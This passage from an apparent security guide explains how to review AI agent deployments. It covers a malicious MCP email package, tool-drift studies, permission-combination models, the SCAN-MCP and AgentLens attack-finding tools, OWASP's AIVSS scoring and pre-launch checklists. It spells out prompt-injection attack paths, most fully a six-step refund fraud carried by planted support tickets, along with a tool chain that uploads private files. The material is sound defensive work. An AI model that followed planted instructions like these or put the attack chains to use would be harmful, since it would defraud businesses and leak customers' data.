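An impostor published an email tool called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. According to Postmark, the email company whose name the tool used, the impostor built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), identifies the same version as the first malicious one.

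The impostor later deleted the package from npm, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that installed copies kept working. The researcher it interviewed estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, partly by assuming that a fifth of the people who downloaded the package were using it. A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have protected a team only if it had also blocked automatic updates.

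MCP servers often change after publication, though most changes are probably harmless. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had more than one version. Just over half had changed their advertised description, packages or web addresses, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a team can't use it to check whether a tool's actions have changed.

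Even a visible change may not prompt a new approval. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands. The update let the agent choose the shell for each command. Old calls still worked, so the update counted as compatible, but a rule written for one shell may not restrict another. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool's inputs widen, although they couldn't determine this for two.

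They also counted how often different rules would have asked for approval across 604 releases of 39 servers.

| When the user has to approve again | Requests |
|---|---|
| The inputs allow something new | 645 |
| The inputs change in any way | 1,197 |
| The inputs or the description change | 2,004 |

The first rule produces the fewest requests but ignores changes to descriptions. Because the model reads those descriptions, an attacker could put instructions in one. The third rule produces about 2.4 more requests per update on average than the first, which is worthwhile for an agent with powerful actions.

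None of these rules detects a tool whose behaviour changes while its inputs and description stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) checks for such changes by repeating recorded test calls and comparing the answers. Across 16 servers, it found seven tools whose behaviour had changed although the recorded server version had not. In a simulated attack, its check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. A malicious supplier might still recognise the test calls and answer them correctly.

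A team can keep a reviewed copy of any tool it runs itself and install only that copy. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the supplier can change it at any time, so the team has to limit what the agent sends there and treat the replies as untrusted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an organisation can vet its own agents rigorously and still be compromised through infrastructure it doesn't own.

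### Parisel's model of combined permissions

A company with twenty agents has 190 pairs to consider. Parisel's model, from July 2026, helps a reviewer decide which to examine first by giving more weight to connections between distant parts of the organisation. It has six steps:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree. The whole company is the root, at depth 0. Departments are at depth 1, teams at depth 2, and individual resources, such as a ledger, at the bottom.
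2. Measure the distance between two different resources as 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of their lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest part of the company that contains both. A resource's distance from itself is 0.
3. Multiply the distance by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2, using the factor of the more sensitive resource.
4. Check whether the agents are connected. Agent U connects to agent V if U can write to a resource that V can read. If two agents can message each other, the connection runs both ways, because a reply can also carry an attack.
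5. Find the largest value for each connected pair. For a shared resource, compare everything U can write with everything V can read. For messaging, compare everything either agent can use.
6. Draw an arrow from U to V if that value is at least as high as a threshold the company has chosen.

The sensitivity factor comes from labels on the tree. Each label records whether a part of the company controls approvals or gives access, and whether confidentiality, integrity (keeping data correct) or both are at stake. Each item also inherits the labels above it, so an integrity-sensitive file in a confidential folder counts as sensitive for both integrity and confidentiality.

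The distance is 0.5 between departments, 0.125 within a department and about 0.03 within a team. Each level down divides the distance by four, and sensitivity can at most double it, so a pair of resources within one department never ranks above a pair that spans two.

### Worked example: tickets and the ledger

Suppose a support agent writes tickets, and a finance agent reads both the tickets and the ledger. The shared tickets connect the agents. The largest value comes from comparing the tickets, which the support agent can write, with the ledger, which the finance agent can read. Support and Finance are separate departments, so the tickets and ledger meet only at the root and D = 0. With a sensitivity factor of 1.5, the value is

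1.5 × 2^−1 = 0.75

Now take two connected agents whose resources all lie within Finance. The resources that are furthest apart share only the department, so D = 1. With the same factor, the value is

1.5 × 2^−3 = 0.1875

A threshold of 0.3 produces an arrow from the support agent to the finance agent, but none between the two agents in Finance. There is an arrow back to the support agent only if the finance agent can write something the support agent reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

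At this threshold, the sensitivity labels don't affect which connections are flagged, because a connection between departments always has a value of at least 0.5 and one within a department never exceeds 0.25. To make sensitivity matter within Finance, the company could set the threshold at 0.15. The pair would then be flagged at a factor of 1.5 but not at a factor of 1, where its value is 0.125.

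### Testing for dangerous combinations

An arrow marks a connection for the reviewer to check and doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Parisel next follows the arrows, including chains of several, to look for three dangerous combinations:

- An agent can influence another agent and also approve that agent's access to something.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its own access.
- An agent can influence another, and their combined reach covers two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

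Suppose the finance agent approves refunds that the support agent then issues. The support agent writes the tickets that the finance agent relies on, so it can influence its own approver. An instruction planted by a customer could reach the finance agent through a ticket and lead it to approve a refund. If company policy separates customer systems from the ledger, the pair also has the third combination. Parisel calls such cases collusion, but they don't require bad intent from either agent.

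The model also requires that the company explicitly allow every arrow and that no agent's reach exceed a separate limit. An agent's reach includes the actions of every agent it can influence. Access to tickets and the ledger gives the finance agent a reach of 0.75, so it would exceed a limit of 0.5 even if it worked alone.

Parisel illustrates the model with ten fictional agents. Two pairs are dangerous in combination even though all four agents stay within their individual limits. The example shows what reviewing one agent at a time can miss, but Parisel designed it to show this and hasn't tested the model on a real company.

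### What the model misses

The model checks static permissions, so it doesn't show that data flows between two agents or that an attack would succeed. Successive arrows in a chain can depend on unrelated resources, so an attacker's text may have no route to follow. The model also doesn't account for timing, and it puts reading a record and deleting it at the same position in the tree.

The results also depend on the tree, labels and threshold the company chooses, and departments are only a rough guide to danger. Suppose one agent in Finance requests payments and sends them once a second agent approves. If the second agent relies on the first one's notes, the risk is the same as with the refunds. But the pair's value is 0.1875, so at a threshold of 0.3 there is no arrow between them and the combination tests leave the pair out.

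A reviewer can fix this by repeating the tests with a threshold of 0, which turns every connection into an arrow. Parisel proves that lowering the threshold never hides a dangerous combination, so the only drawback is a longer list to check.

Some combinations involve no connection between agents. Suppose one agent can register suppliers, another can enter invoices, and the payment system automatically pays any invoice from a registered supplier. Neither agent reads what the other writes, so even a threshold of 0 produces no arrow between them. An attacker who fooled both agents could still get a false invoice paid.

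*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither could reach alone. Links between pairs of capabilities can't represent this without extra nodes for the combined conditions. Spera uses rules with several conditions, such as "a registered supplier and an invoice lead to a payment". The method starts from everything the agents can do and applies the rules until they produce nothing new.

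The reviewer has to know the rules and can miss a danger if one is left out. Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once, although most of these dependencies are presumably harmless.

### Attack graphs and flow analysis

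Parisel contrasts the model with classical attack graphs, which Ammann, Sheyner and their colleagues studied in 2002. In an attack graph, every step has explicit preconditions and a result. For the refund example, the steps would be:

1. A customer can submit a ticket, and the support agent copies the customer's words into it. The attacker's text is now in the ticket.
2. The finance agent reads the ticket and can approve refunds. If it follows the text, it approves a false refund.
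3. The support agent issues approved refunds. The attacker receives the money.

This gives testers a specific attack to try and shows designers which preconditions to remove. It takes more work than Parisel's model, and the reviewer has to think of each step. As in the rest of the review, the reviewer should assume that the model follows planted instructions.

Flow analysis starts from the tools' code. SCAN-MCP, a system by Zha and colleagues, uses a language model to judge, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply something the second uses. Fixed rules then keep chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation. The language model proposes an attack for each chain, and people can test these attacks in an isolated environment.

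In a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 dangerous chains of tools, and the researchers reproduced 19 of the attacks. One chain opened an attacker's web page, clicked its file-selection button and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. None of the 19 attacks worked when the researchers ran only the last tool in the chain, which is strong evidence that testing tools individually misses real faults.

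SCAN-MCP also misses some chains. With its filters off, it found eight more real chains but made many more false reports. Across all 10,121 servers, it produced 8,422 chain reports, most of which nobody has checked. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) used a different method on 15,452 code repositories and found 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. The two methods count different things, so neither total shows how common such faults are.

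| Method | What a link means | What the reviewer needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisel's model | One agent could influence another | Permissions, a resource tree and labels | Doesn't show that an attack would work |
| Attack graph | One step makes the next possible | Preconditions for every step | Misses steps nobody thought of |
| SCAN-MCP | One tool could feed or enable another | The tools' source code | Covers only tools on the same server |

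That last gap matters because many agents use tools from several suppliers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) offers a simpler classification that a reviewer can apply by hand to all of these tools. The reviewer labels each tool with the part of the lethal trifecta it provides: outside text, private data or a way to send data out. If agents that share a memory or a ticket queue have all three between them, the reviewer should draw an attack graph for that group.

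## How can a reviewer test and score the answers?

Most of what a reviewer knows by this stage comes from diagrams, settings pages and the team's account, any of which may be wrong or out of date. The reviewer should pick out the claims that the design's safety depends on, such as the shop's £50 limit on refunds, and check them on the running system.

### Five checks on the running system

These checks are safest to run on a copy of the system that has the same software, rules and permissions but test accounts instead of real customers. The team should also compare the copy's settings with the live ones, because a rule that works on the copy may be missing from the live system.

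| Check | What a pass supports | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| Compare granted permissions with used ones | The agent had no spare access during the period the logs cover | The agent holds access that nobody has shown it needs |
| Try a forbidden call with the agent's credentials | The system refuses that call by that route | The limit doesn't work on that route, however well the model behaves |
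| Plant a harmless instruction in each untrusted source | Very little, if the model merely ignored it | An outsider can steer the agent through that source |
| Revoke a token and time the effect | Access ends within the measured time at the services tested | An attacker keeps access for longer than the team assumed |
| Rehearse a stop and a rollback | Those staff can do both for that task | The team can't count on stopping the agent or undoing its work in time |

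A failure in the first row is a reason to remove access but doesn't prove that an attack path exists. In the other rows, one failure disproves the team's claim, while a pass covers only what the tester tried.

Comparing the shop's permissions with its logs can reveal access that nobody recorded, as well as spare access. If the logs contain an action that none of the listed permissions allows, the agent has a credential missing from the team's list, as happened at PocketOS.

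The tester should send the forbidden call directly instead of asking the agent to make it. If the agent declines to issue a £51 refund, the tester learns how the model behaves but not whether the payment system would block the refund. Using the agent's token, the tester requests a £51 refund on a test order, which the payment system should refuse, then a £49 refund, which should go through. Without the second call, the refusal might only mean that the token had expired. The tester should repeat both calls on every route, because one of them may lack the safeguard, as Railway's API did. The tester should also try to reuse an old approval, which worked in one of Jing's tests.

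Each planted instruction needs a marker unique to its source. A product review might ask the agent to look up order HERON-17, which doesn't exist, and a supplier's document might ask for HERON-18. The logs then show whether each marker reached the context, a requested tool call, or a call that ran. A marker in the context proves that outsiders' text from that source reaches the model. If the model ignores the instruction, that proves much less. Even after ignoring ten in a row, it could still obey as many as 26% of such instructions, at a 95% confidence level, and an attacker would word them more persuasively. The tester should also search later sessions for the markers, because an agent may save them in memory.

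To time a revocation, the tester runs a script that reads one test record every second, then revokes the token while the script is running. The delay is the time from the revocation to the last successful read. If the database updates its list of revoked tokens every five minutes, one trial could give any delay from almost nothing to five minutes. The tester should therefore run several trials and record the longest delay. The tester should also check that the refresh token no longer produces new tokens.

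To test the stop and rollback, the tester has the agent start changing fifty test records, triggers an alert partway through, and measures the time from the alert to the agent's last change. Staff then undo the agent's work while other people keep editing the same records. The rollback should remove all the agent's changes and keep everyone else's. Staff react faster when they expect a drill, so at least one drill should be unannounced.

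A new model or tool can invalidate any of these results, so the team should save the checks and rerun them after each change. SC Media's *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project* describes a project that supports this with customisable scenarios for testing agents against known threats.

### AgentLens

These checks cover only the attack paths a reviewer has thought of. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a system that finds paths in an agent's source code before deployment and then tries to trigger them. It has three stages:

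1. **Build a graph.** AgentLens reads the code and settings. Each component, such as a tool or a memory store, becomes a node, and each call or flow of data becomes an arrow. It marks nodes with weaknesses from public vulnerability databases and from its own scan of the code. It also records guardrails, such as input checks and approval steps, as conditions that an attack has to meet or get around.
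2. **Find paths.** It searches from each place where an attacker could supply text to each dangerous operation, such as running a command, and removes duplicates. A language model then writes a disguised attack for each path.
3. **Run the attacks.** AgentLens hides each attack in a realistic task of up to five turns and runs the agent with its normal defences. It reports a fault only if the agent actually does something that breaks a security condition set in advance. Security experts then check the findings.

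Lv and colleagues tested five popular open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Nodes with weaknesses | Attack paths | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

Goose had almost ten times as many weak nodes as Roo-Code but only two more confirmed faults. Counting weak nodes is therefore a poor way to judge an agent, because many of them don't give an attacker a path to anything dangerous. An audit took about 40 minutes on average, and 12 of the 44 faults now have entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

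Nobody knows how many faults these five agents have, so the table can't show how many AgentLens missed. To measure how often it misses faults, Lv and colleagues collected 20 known faults in another agent, OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15, missed five and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the language model it relied on, found no faults in one attempt by itself and two in each of two others, so the graph and the live tests help. Because the sample is small, the true share of faults missed could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and as many as 18% of reports could be false alarms.

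A confirmed fault is also not always a complete attack path. In one case, Aider fetched an internal address that cloud servers use to get information about themselves. An attacker could have written the project file that contained the address, but the auditor's instruction also told Aider to fetch it, and Aider asks the user to confirm such requests. Failing to check the address is a fault, but an attacker would still need the user's help to exploit it. In two of the 12 published faults, the user is listed as the source of the attack. These faults matter for an agent that several people share, but much less for a developer working alone.

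AgentLens needs the source code, and its tests so far cover mainly coding agents. It looks for faults in the agent's software, so the team still has to measure how long it takes to revoke access and practice stopping the agent.

### OWASP's scoring system

When a review confirms more faults than a team can fix at once, OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) can help the team decide what to fix first by rating each fault from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest, and *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates it to 19 March 2026.

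OWASP starts with the fault's score in version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used measure of how severe a software fault is. It then adds to that score according to ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows the scores from an OWASP example in which an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers.

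| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0 |
| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions, not actions | Plain language drives tools and planning | 1 |
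| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Identity | Fixed identity or service account | Limited changes, such as one per tool | Takes on different roles freely | 0 |
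| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex groups of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 1 |

The formula has two parts. The first calculates the uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS_Base) × (Factor_Sum / 10) × ThM

The second gives the final score, rounded to one decimal place:

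AIVSS = (CVSS_Base + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the fault, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.50 if the fault is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong ones. A final score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

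The online assistant's fault has a CVSS score of 2.1, and its factors add up to 6.5. With the default multipliers, the uplift is

(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

and the final score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1. The fault therefore goes from Low to High. OWASP interprets such a large uplift as a sign that the team should restrict the agent rather than just patch the fault. That is useful advice for an architecture review, where the finding is often about what the agent can do.

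The example also shows how much a score can depend on one judgment. OWASP gives the assistant a 1 for self-modification because the attacker's messages change its goals. But OWASP's scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and this assistant has no tools. A score of 0.5 seems closer to the guide and would lower the final score to 6.7, which is Medium.

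### Two agents with the same total

If autonomy, powerful actions and broad access are most dangerous together, a good score should separate an agent that has all three from one that has none. For example, a payments agent might pay suppliers without approval, have wide control of the finance systems and be able to take on any employee's role. A research assistant might have poor logs and a long memory, but only search the company's documents and draft summaries, with a person approving everything it does.

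| Factor | Payments agent | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Tools | 1 | 0 |
| Language | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 1 |
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

For a fault with a CVSS score of 6.0, both agents get 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.94, which rounds to 7.9. The formula uses only the total of the ten factors, so it doesn't distinguish between the agents.

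In practice the two agents would probably get different CVSS scores, because CVSS measures how much damage a fault can do, and the payments agent can do more. In OWASP's examples, the online assistant and an agent with a compromised software library both have a factor total of 6.5, but their CVSS scores are 2.1 and 9.3, so their final scores are 7.1 and 9.7. The gap comes entirely from CVSS, and the uplift narrows it from 7.2 points to 2.6.

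The formula is also a poor guide to what to fix. If the company required approval for every payment, the payments agent's autonomy would fall to 0 and its score to 7.6. Giving the research assistant complete logs would lower its score by the same amount, even though better logs would only help people investigate a false payment, which approval could stop.

The overall score barely accounts for standing access. A permanent service account scores 0 for identity, no matter how much it can reach. Replacing that account with short-lived tokens for individual tools could raise the identity score to 0.5. A lower score for tools might cancel out this increase, but the overall score still wouldn't reflect how long the access lasts.

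Quadri (2026), who works for the agent-governance company Veldt Labs, argues in *KYA* that adding up risk factors misses how they compound. *KYA* also starts with a sum, on a scale of up to 100, but multiplies it when an agent has a dangerous combination of factors. It multiplies the score by 1.5, for example, when an agent both runs code and accepts users' input, and by 1.3 when an agent acts alone with write access to a live system. The combined multiplier can't exceed 2. In a test on six agent designs, the multiplier moved two into a higher risk band, and two others were already in the top band. Quadri chose the weights partly by expert judgement and hasn't yet calibrated them against real outcomes.

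No formula based on a few general properties can replace tracing the attack path. Multiplying the scores for autonomy, tools and access would give the payments agent 1 and the research assistant 0, but it would also give 0 to an agent with no autonomy whose tokens a thief could use directly, as happened with Drift's tokens.

### Credit for untested controls

The mitigation factor can change the score more than any of the ten properties. The maximum score is 10, but it drops to 8.3 if a team claims partial controls, which rules out a Critical rating, and to 6.7 if the team claims strong controls, which also rules out a High rating.

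OWASP's instructions conflict on what a team has to prove. OWASP tells assessors to use a multiplier of 1.00 unless they can demonstrate effective, validated controls. But the accompanying table counts unvalidated controls as partial and gives them 0.83. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an unvalidated control would cut the score from 9.9 to 8.2, moving the fault from Critical to High.

The stricter reading is better. A reviewer should keep the factor at 1.00 until the control has refused a forbidden call. Even then, 0.67 is only a provisional figure that OWASP's contributors agreed on and plan to adjust as organisations report results.

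### Do reviewers agree, and do scores predict attacks?

No published study appears to have tested whether two reviewers would give the same fault the same AIVSS score, or whether attackers exploit high-scoring faults more often. OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, and they ranked access control violations as the most severe of its ten agent risks. OWASP calls the survey an external validation signal, but the respondents were contributors to the project, and ranking general risks doesn't test the AIVSS formula.

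The best evidence on whether reviewers agree concerns CVSS, which provides the starting score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 professional CVSS users to rate common types of fault and found that they applied several of the ratings inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same faults again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings.

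That study used CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0 replaces Scope, one of the three ratings that users applied inconsistently, so agreement may have improved. But a reviewer using AIVSS must then make 12 more judgements, one for each of the ten factors and two multipliers. The inconsistencies in OWASP's own examples suggest that reviewers will disagree on some of these too.

Newer scales for agents have the same gap. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates how far an AI system directs itself, acknowledges that each of its scores comes from a single rater and that nobody has measured agreement between raters.

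Evidence on how well scores predict attacks is also discouraging. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS and three other scoring systems on 600 faults in Microsoft products and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. One of them, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a fault within 30 days. Among faults that attackers were later known to have exploited, fewer than 20% had ever reached an estimate of 50% beforehand. A low estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because most faults are never exploited, but a team that waited for a high one would usually have acted too late. CVSS did tend to give higher scores to the faults that attackers later exploited.

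Scores also change when the formula does. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used AIVSS version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor total. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor total of 5.0 came out at 6.7. Version 0.8 gives 9.4 for the same inputs with its default multipliers. The threat would go from Medium to Critical on the current severity bands.

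### A score or a pass-or-fail rule?

The alternative is to decide whether any complete attack path exists. A deployment fails if there is at least one path where:

- an attacker can supply the first step
- no tested control outside the model blocks any later step
- the harm at the end is greater than the organisation has agreed to accept

The Rule of Two is a simpler rule of this kind, based on an agent's general properties instead of its actual paths.

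Under this rule, the payments agent fails if a supplier's email can lead to a large false payment. The research assistant passes if its summaries can't leak data through links or images and the company accepts the harm a wrong summary could do. Its poor logs are still worth fixing, but they don't make it as dangerous as the payments agent.

The rule's main advantage is that it identifies what to change. Blocking any one step closes the path, and good marks for logging can't make up for an unguarded payment. The rule also accounts for how systems connect. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in industrial networks, an attacker's route through connecting machines often matters more than the severity of any single fault. The paper compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in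 2015, and their results differed greatly.

The rule can't reveal an attack path that the reviewer missed. It also depends on how much harm the organisation will accept, and a manager who wants to launch can raise that limit. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers agree when they apply the rule.

It also doesn't help a team with thirty open paths decide where to start, or show progress when the team halves a possible loss that is still too large. A score does both, and it fits the systems security teams already use to track faults. In Wunder and colleagues' survey of CVSS users, 85% found the scoring system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

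A decision tree falls between the two. Koscinski and colleagues describe SSVC, the tree that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses. Its questions cover whether attackers already exploit a fault, how much control they would gain, whether they could automate the attack, and how badly it would affect essential work and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, ranging from monitoring the fault to fixing it as soon as possible. OWASP is developing a version for agents, to use alongside AIVSS.

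The pass-or-fail rule is better for deciding whether to launch, because it depends on facts the team can test. A score is more useful afterwards, for deciding which remaining faults to fix first. OWASP advises using only the score's bands for this, so a fault at 9.7 is no more urgent than one at 9.4. Within a band, the team can start with the attack path that could cause the greatest loss before anyone stops the agent.

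## What does a complete review look like for one deployment?

A pass-or-fail decision works best if the reviewer and the team agree, before anyone knows the answers, which ones would stop the launch. Otherwise, a team close to its launch date will find reasons to excuse a bad answer. The table lists fourteen questions and the answer to each that would stop the launch. "Accepted loss" means the largest loss from one incident that the owner has agreed to in writing.

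| Subject | Question | Evidence to demand | Answer that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the agent's job, and could simpler software do it? | A job description that includes what the agent must never do | Nobody can say which requests fall outside the job |
| Owner | Who answers for its losses? | One person's name, and proof that they can switch the agent off | No named person, or one without that power |
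| Inputs | Who can write text that reaches the model? | A list of sources, and the full log of an ordinary run to compare it with | The log contains a source that the list doesn't |
| Worst loss | What is the most each action could cost before someone stops the agent? | Loss per call, call rate and measured stopping time | More than the accepted loss |
| Limits | What enforces each limit? | A forbidden call that the system refused | Only the prompt enforces a limit that the accepted loss depends on |
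| Authority | Whose rights does the agent use? | A low-privileged user's request for a sensitive record, and the refusal | Users can get things through the agent that they couldn't get themselves |
| Credentials | How long does each one last, and what could a thief do with it? | Expiry dates and a timed revocation | A long-lived credential that could cause more than the accepted loss |
| Unattended work | When does the agent run, and who is on duty then? | Its triggers, its longest run and the staff rota | It runs at hours when nobody could stop it |
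| Approvals | What does the approver see? | The real approval screen, and results from planted bad requests | The screen shows only the agent's own description |
| Connections | Which other agents, tools and records can influence it? | A map of who can change each record that a limit relies on | An outsider can change one of those records |
| Tools | Who can change a tool after approval? | The approved version, its publisher and the update settings | Updates reach the live agent without a fresh review |
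| Logs | Can someone outside the team reconstruct an action? | One real action that they followed from request to result | The log omits the user or the arguments, or the agent can edit it |
| Stopping and undoing | How long does each take? | A timed rehearsal of both | Nobody has rehearsed, or the agent's tokens still work after the stop |
| Changes | What reopens the review? | An expiry date, and a list of triggers in the release process | A new model or tool can go live without a review |

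If the team has no evidence for an answer, the question stays open and the team delays the launch. Several of the answers that block a launch depend on the accepted loss, so the table is stricter for agents with powerful actions. An agent that only labels messages could pass even with a key that is valid for a year, if the key is limited to labeling.

Logs matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because staff often can't reproduce a fault by running the agent again. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the same input can lead to different actions. The log therefore has to record what the model read and requested at the time.

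### What the published checklists agree on and leave out

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners end their guidance with an appendix of 18 prerequisites for introducing agents. Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk* covers similar topics for software designers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for any organisation that deploys agents. All three recommend that, before an agent goes live, organisations limit what it can access.

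Microsoft and IMDA also agree that the most important limits shouldn't depend on the model. Microsoft recommends fixed controls that block prohibited actions whatever the model produces. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers approval steps that the system enforces, because an agent may bypass or "forget" one that exists only in its prompt. IMDA also advises attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions work.

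The six agencies' appendix is the most specific about credentials. It calls for limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes a job needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. But it doesn't mention human approval, and it refers to an owner who accepts the risks of each component but has no instruction to name one. The main text of the guidance covers both, along with rollback and detailed logs, so a team that uses only the appendix would miss some of the agencies' most useful advice.

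Microsoft gives better guidance on managing an agent over its lifetime. It calls for every agent to have a responsible team or individual, and for rules on registering, approving, expiring and decommissioning it. But a team is a weak choice of owner, because each member can assume that someone else is watching the agent.

Neither the appendix nor Microsoft's list includes a question about maximum loss or specifies an answer that should stop a launch. IMDA lists ten factors that affect risk, including reversibility and task complexity, but sets no thresholds for them. Two reviewers could therefore agree that an agent's refunds are hard to reverse and still disagree about whether to launch the agent.

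This omission is understandable, because a government agency can't know how much loss a particular shop or hospital can tolerate. *Securing Agentic AI* adds that there is no agreed way to measure the likelihood and blast radius of a harmful action while an agent is running. An organisation can still set a figure for the loss it will accept from its own deployment, and the review is of little use without one.

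ISACA's *Four Governance Questions to Ask Before an AI Agent Goes Live* is the most concrete of these sources on evidence. For every tool, ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, wants an owner, a business reason, a record of the data it can access, its known side effects, an approved version and a review date. It also asks whether future updates will trigger a new review, which would have mattered to anyone who had approved an early version of the false Postmark tool.

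### An illustrative customer-support agent

Suppose an online retailer plans to launch a customer-support agent. The example and its figures are invented. Anyone can submit a ticket through a public web form, and the agent reads every ticket. It can open any of 400,000 customer records and refund up to €500 to any account without approval. It uses a single key, valid for a year, for both the customer database and the payment system.

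The payment system accepts one refund every two seconds. Staff would need four hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. The owner, the head of customer service, has accepted a loss of up to €5,000 per incident.

The team has chosen a robust model. Each malicious ticket has only a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent, which matches the single-attempt rate for Claude Mythos Preview on one Gray Swan benchmark. But tickets are free, so an attacker can send 500 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

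1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The attack path has six steps:

1. The attacker submits tickets that resemble a note from the payments team. The note describes a backlog of approved refunds and gives a "settlement account" for them.
2. The agent's software puts each ticket into the context, alongside the retailer's own instructions.
3. The model treats one of the notes as genuine.
4. The agent uses its key to search customer records for expensive orders.
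5. For each order, it requests a €500 refund to the attacker's account. The payment system recognises the key and pays.
6. The agent continues until staff stop it four hours later.

Four hours is 14,400 seconds, which is enough time for 7,200 refunds. At €500 each, the retailer could lose €3.6 million.

That figure is a maximum, because a single run would probably fill the model's context or crash well before four hours were up. But an attacker who found wording that worked could send it again, and 11 refunds would exceed the accepted loss.

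An attacker could also use the same tickets to extract personal data. The agent replies to whoever wrote in, so the attacker could have it copy other customers' addresses into its answer. At one record every two seconds, reading all 400,000 would take more than nine days, so staff would probably interrupt the attack. A thief with the key could copy the database much faster.

### Redesigning the agent

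The retailer can't remove the first two steps of the attack path, because a support agent has to read what strangers write. A better model would make the third step less likely. The retailer controls the other three steps, which account for most of the blocking answers.

| Subject | Why the first design fails | What the retailer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | €3.6 million, against an accepted €5,000 | Automatic refunds stop at €50 each and €2,000 a day |
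| Limits | Only the prompt restricts where refunds go | The payment system pays only the original card and enforces both caps |
| Authority | Any ticket can lead to any customer's record | The agent can open only the record of the ticket's customer |
| Credentials | A year-long key that works from any computer | Just-in-time access for one ticket at a time |
| Unattended work | Nobody can stop the agent at night | An on-call employee can switch it off |
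| Logs | They identify the key but not the ticket | Every action records the ticket, the customer and the arguments |

An employee must now approve refunds above €50. The approval screen shows the order, the card and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken from the payment system.

"The ticket's customer" has to mean the account that was logged in when someone submitted the ticket. If the software took the name from the ticket's text, an attacker could type another customer's name and get that customer's record. People can still submit a ticket without logging in, but the agent can't open any records for them.

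Likewise, the "original card" has to be the one that paid for the order, not an editable field in the customer record.

| | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 500 malicious tickets produce a hijack | 39% | 39% |
| Records that one hijacked ticket can reach | 400,000 | 1 |
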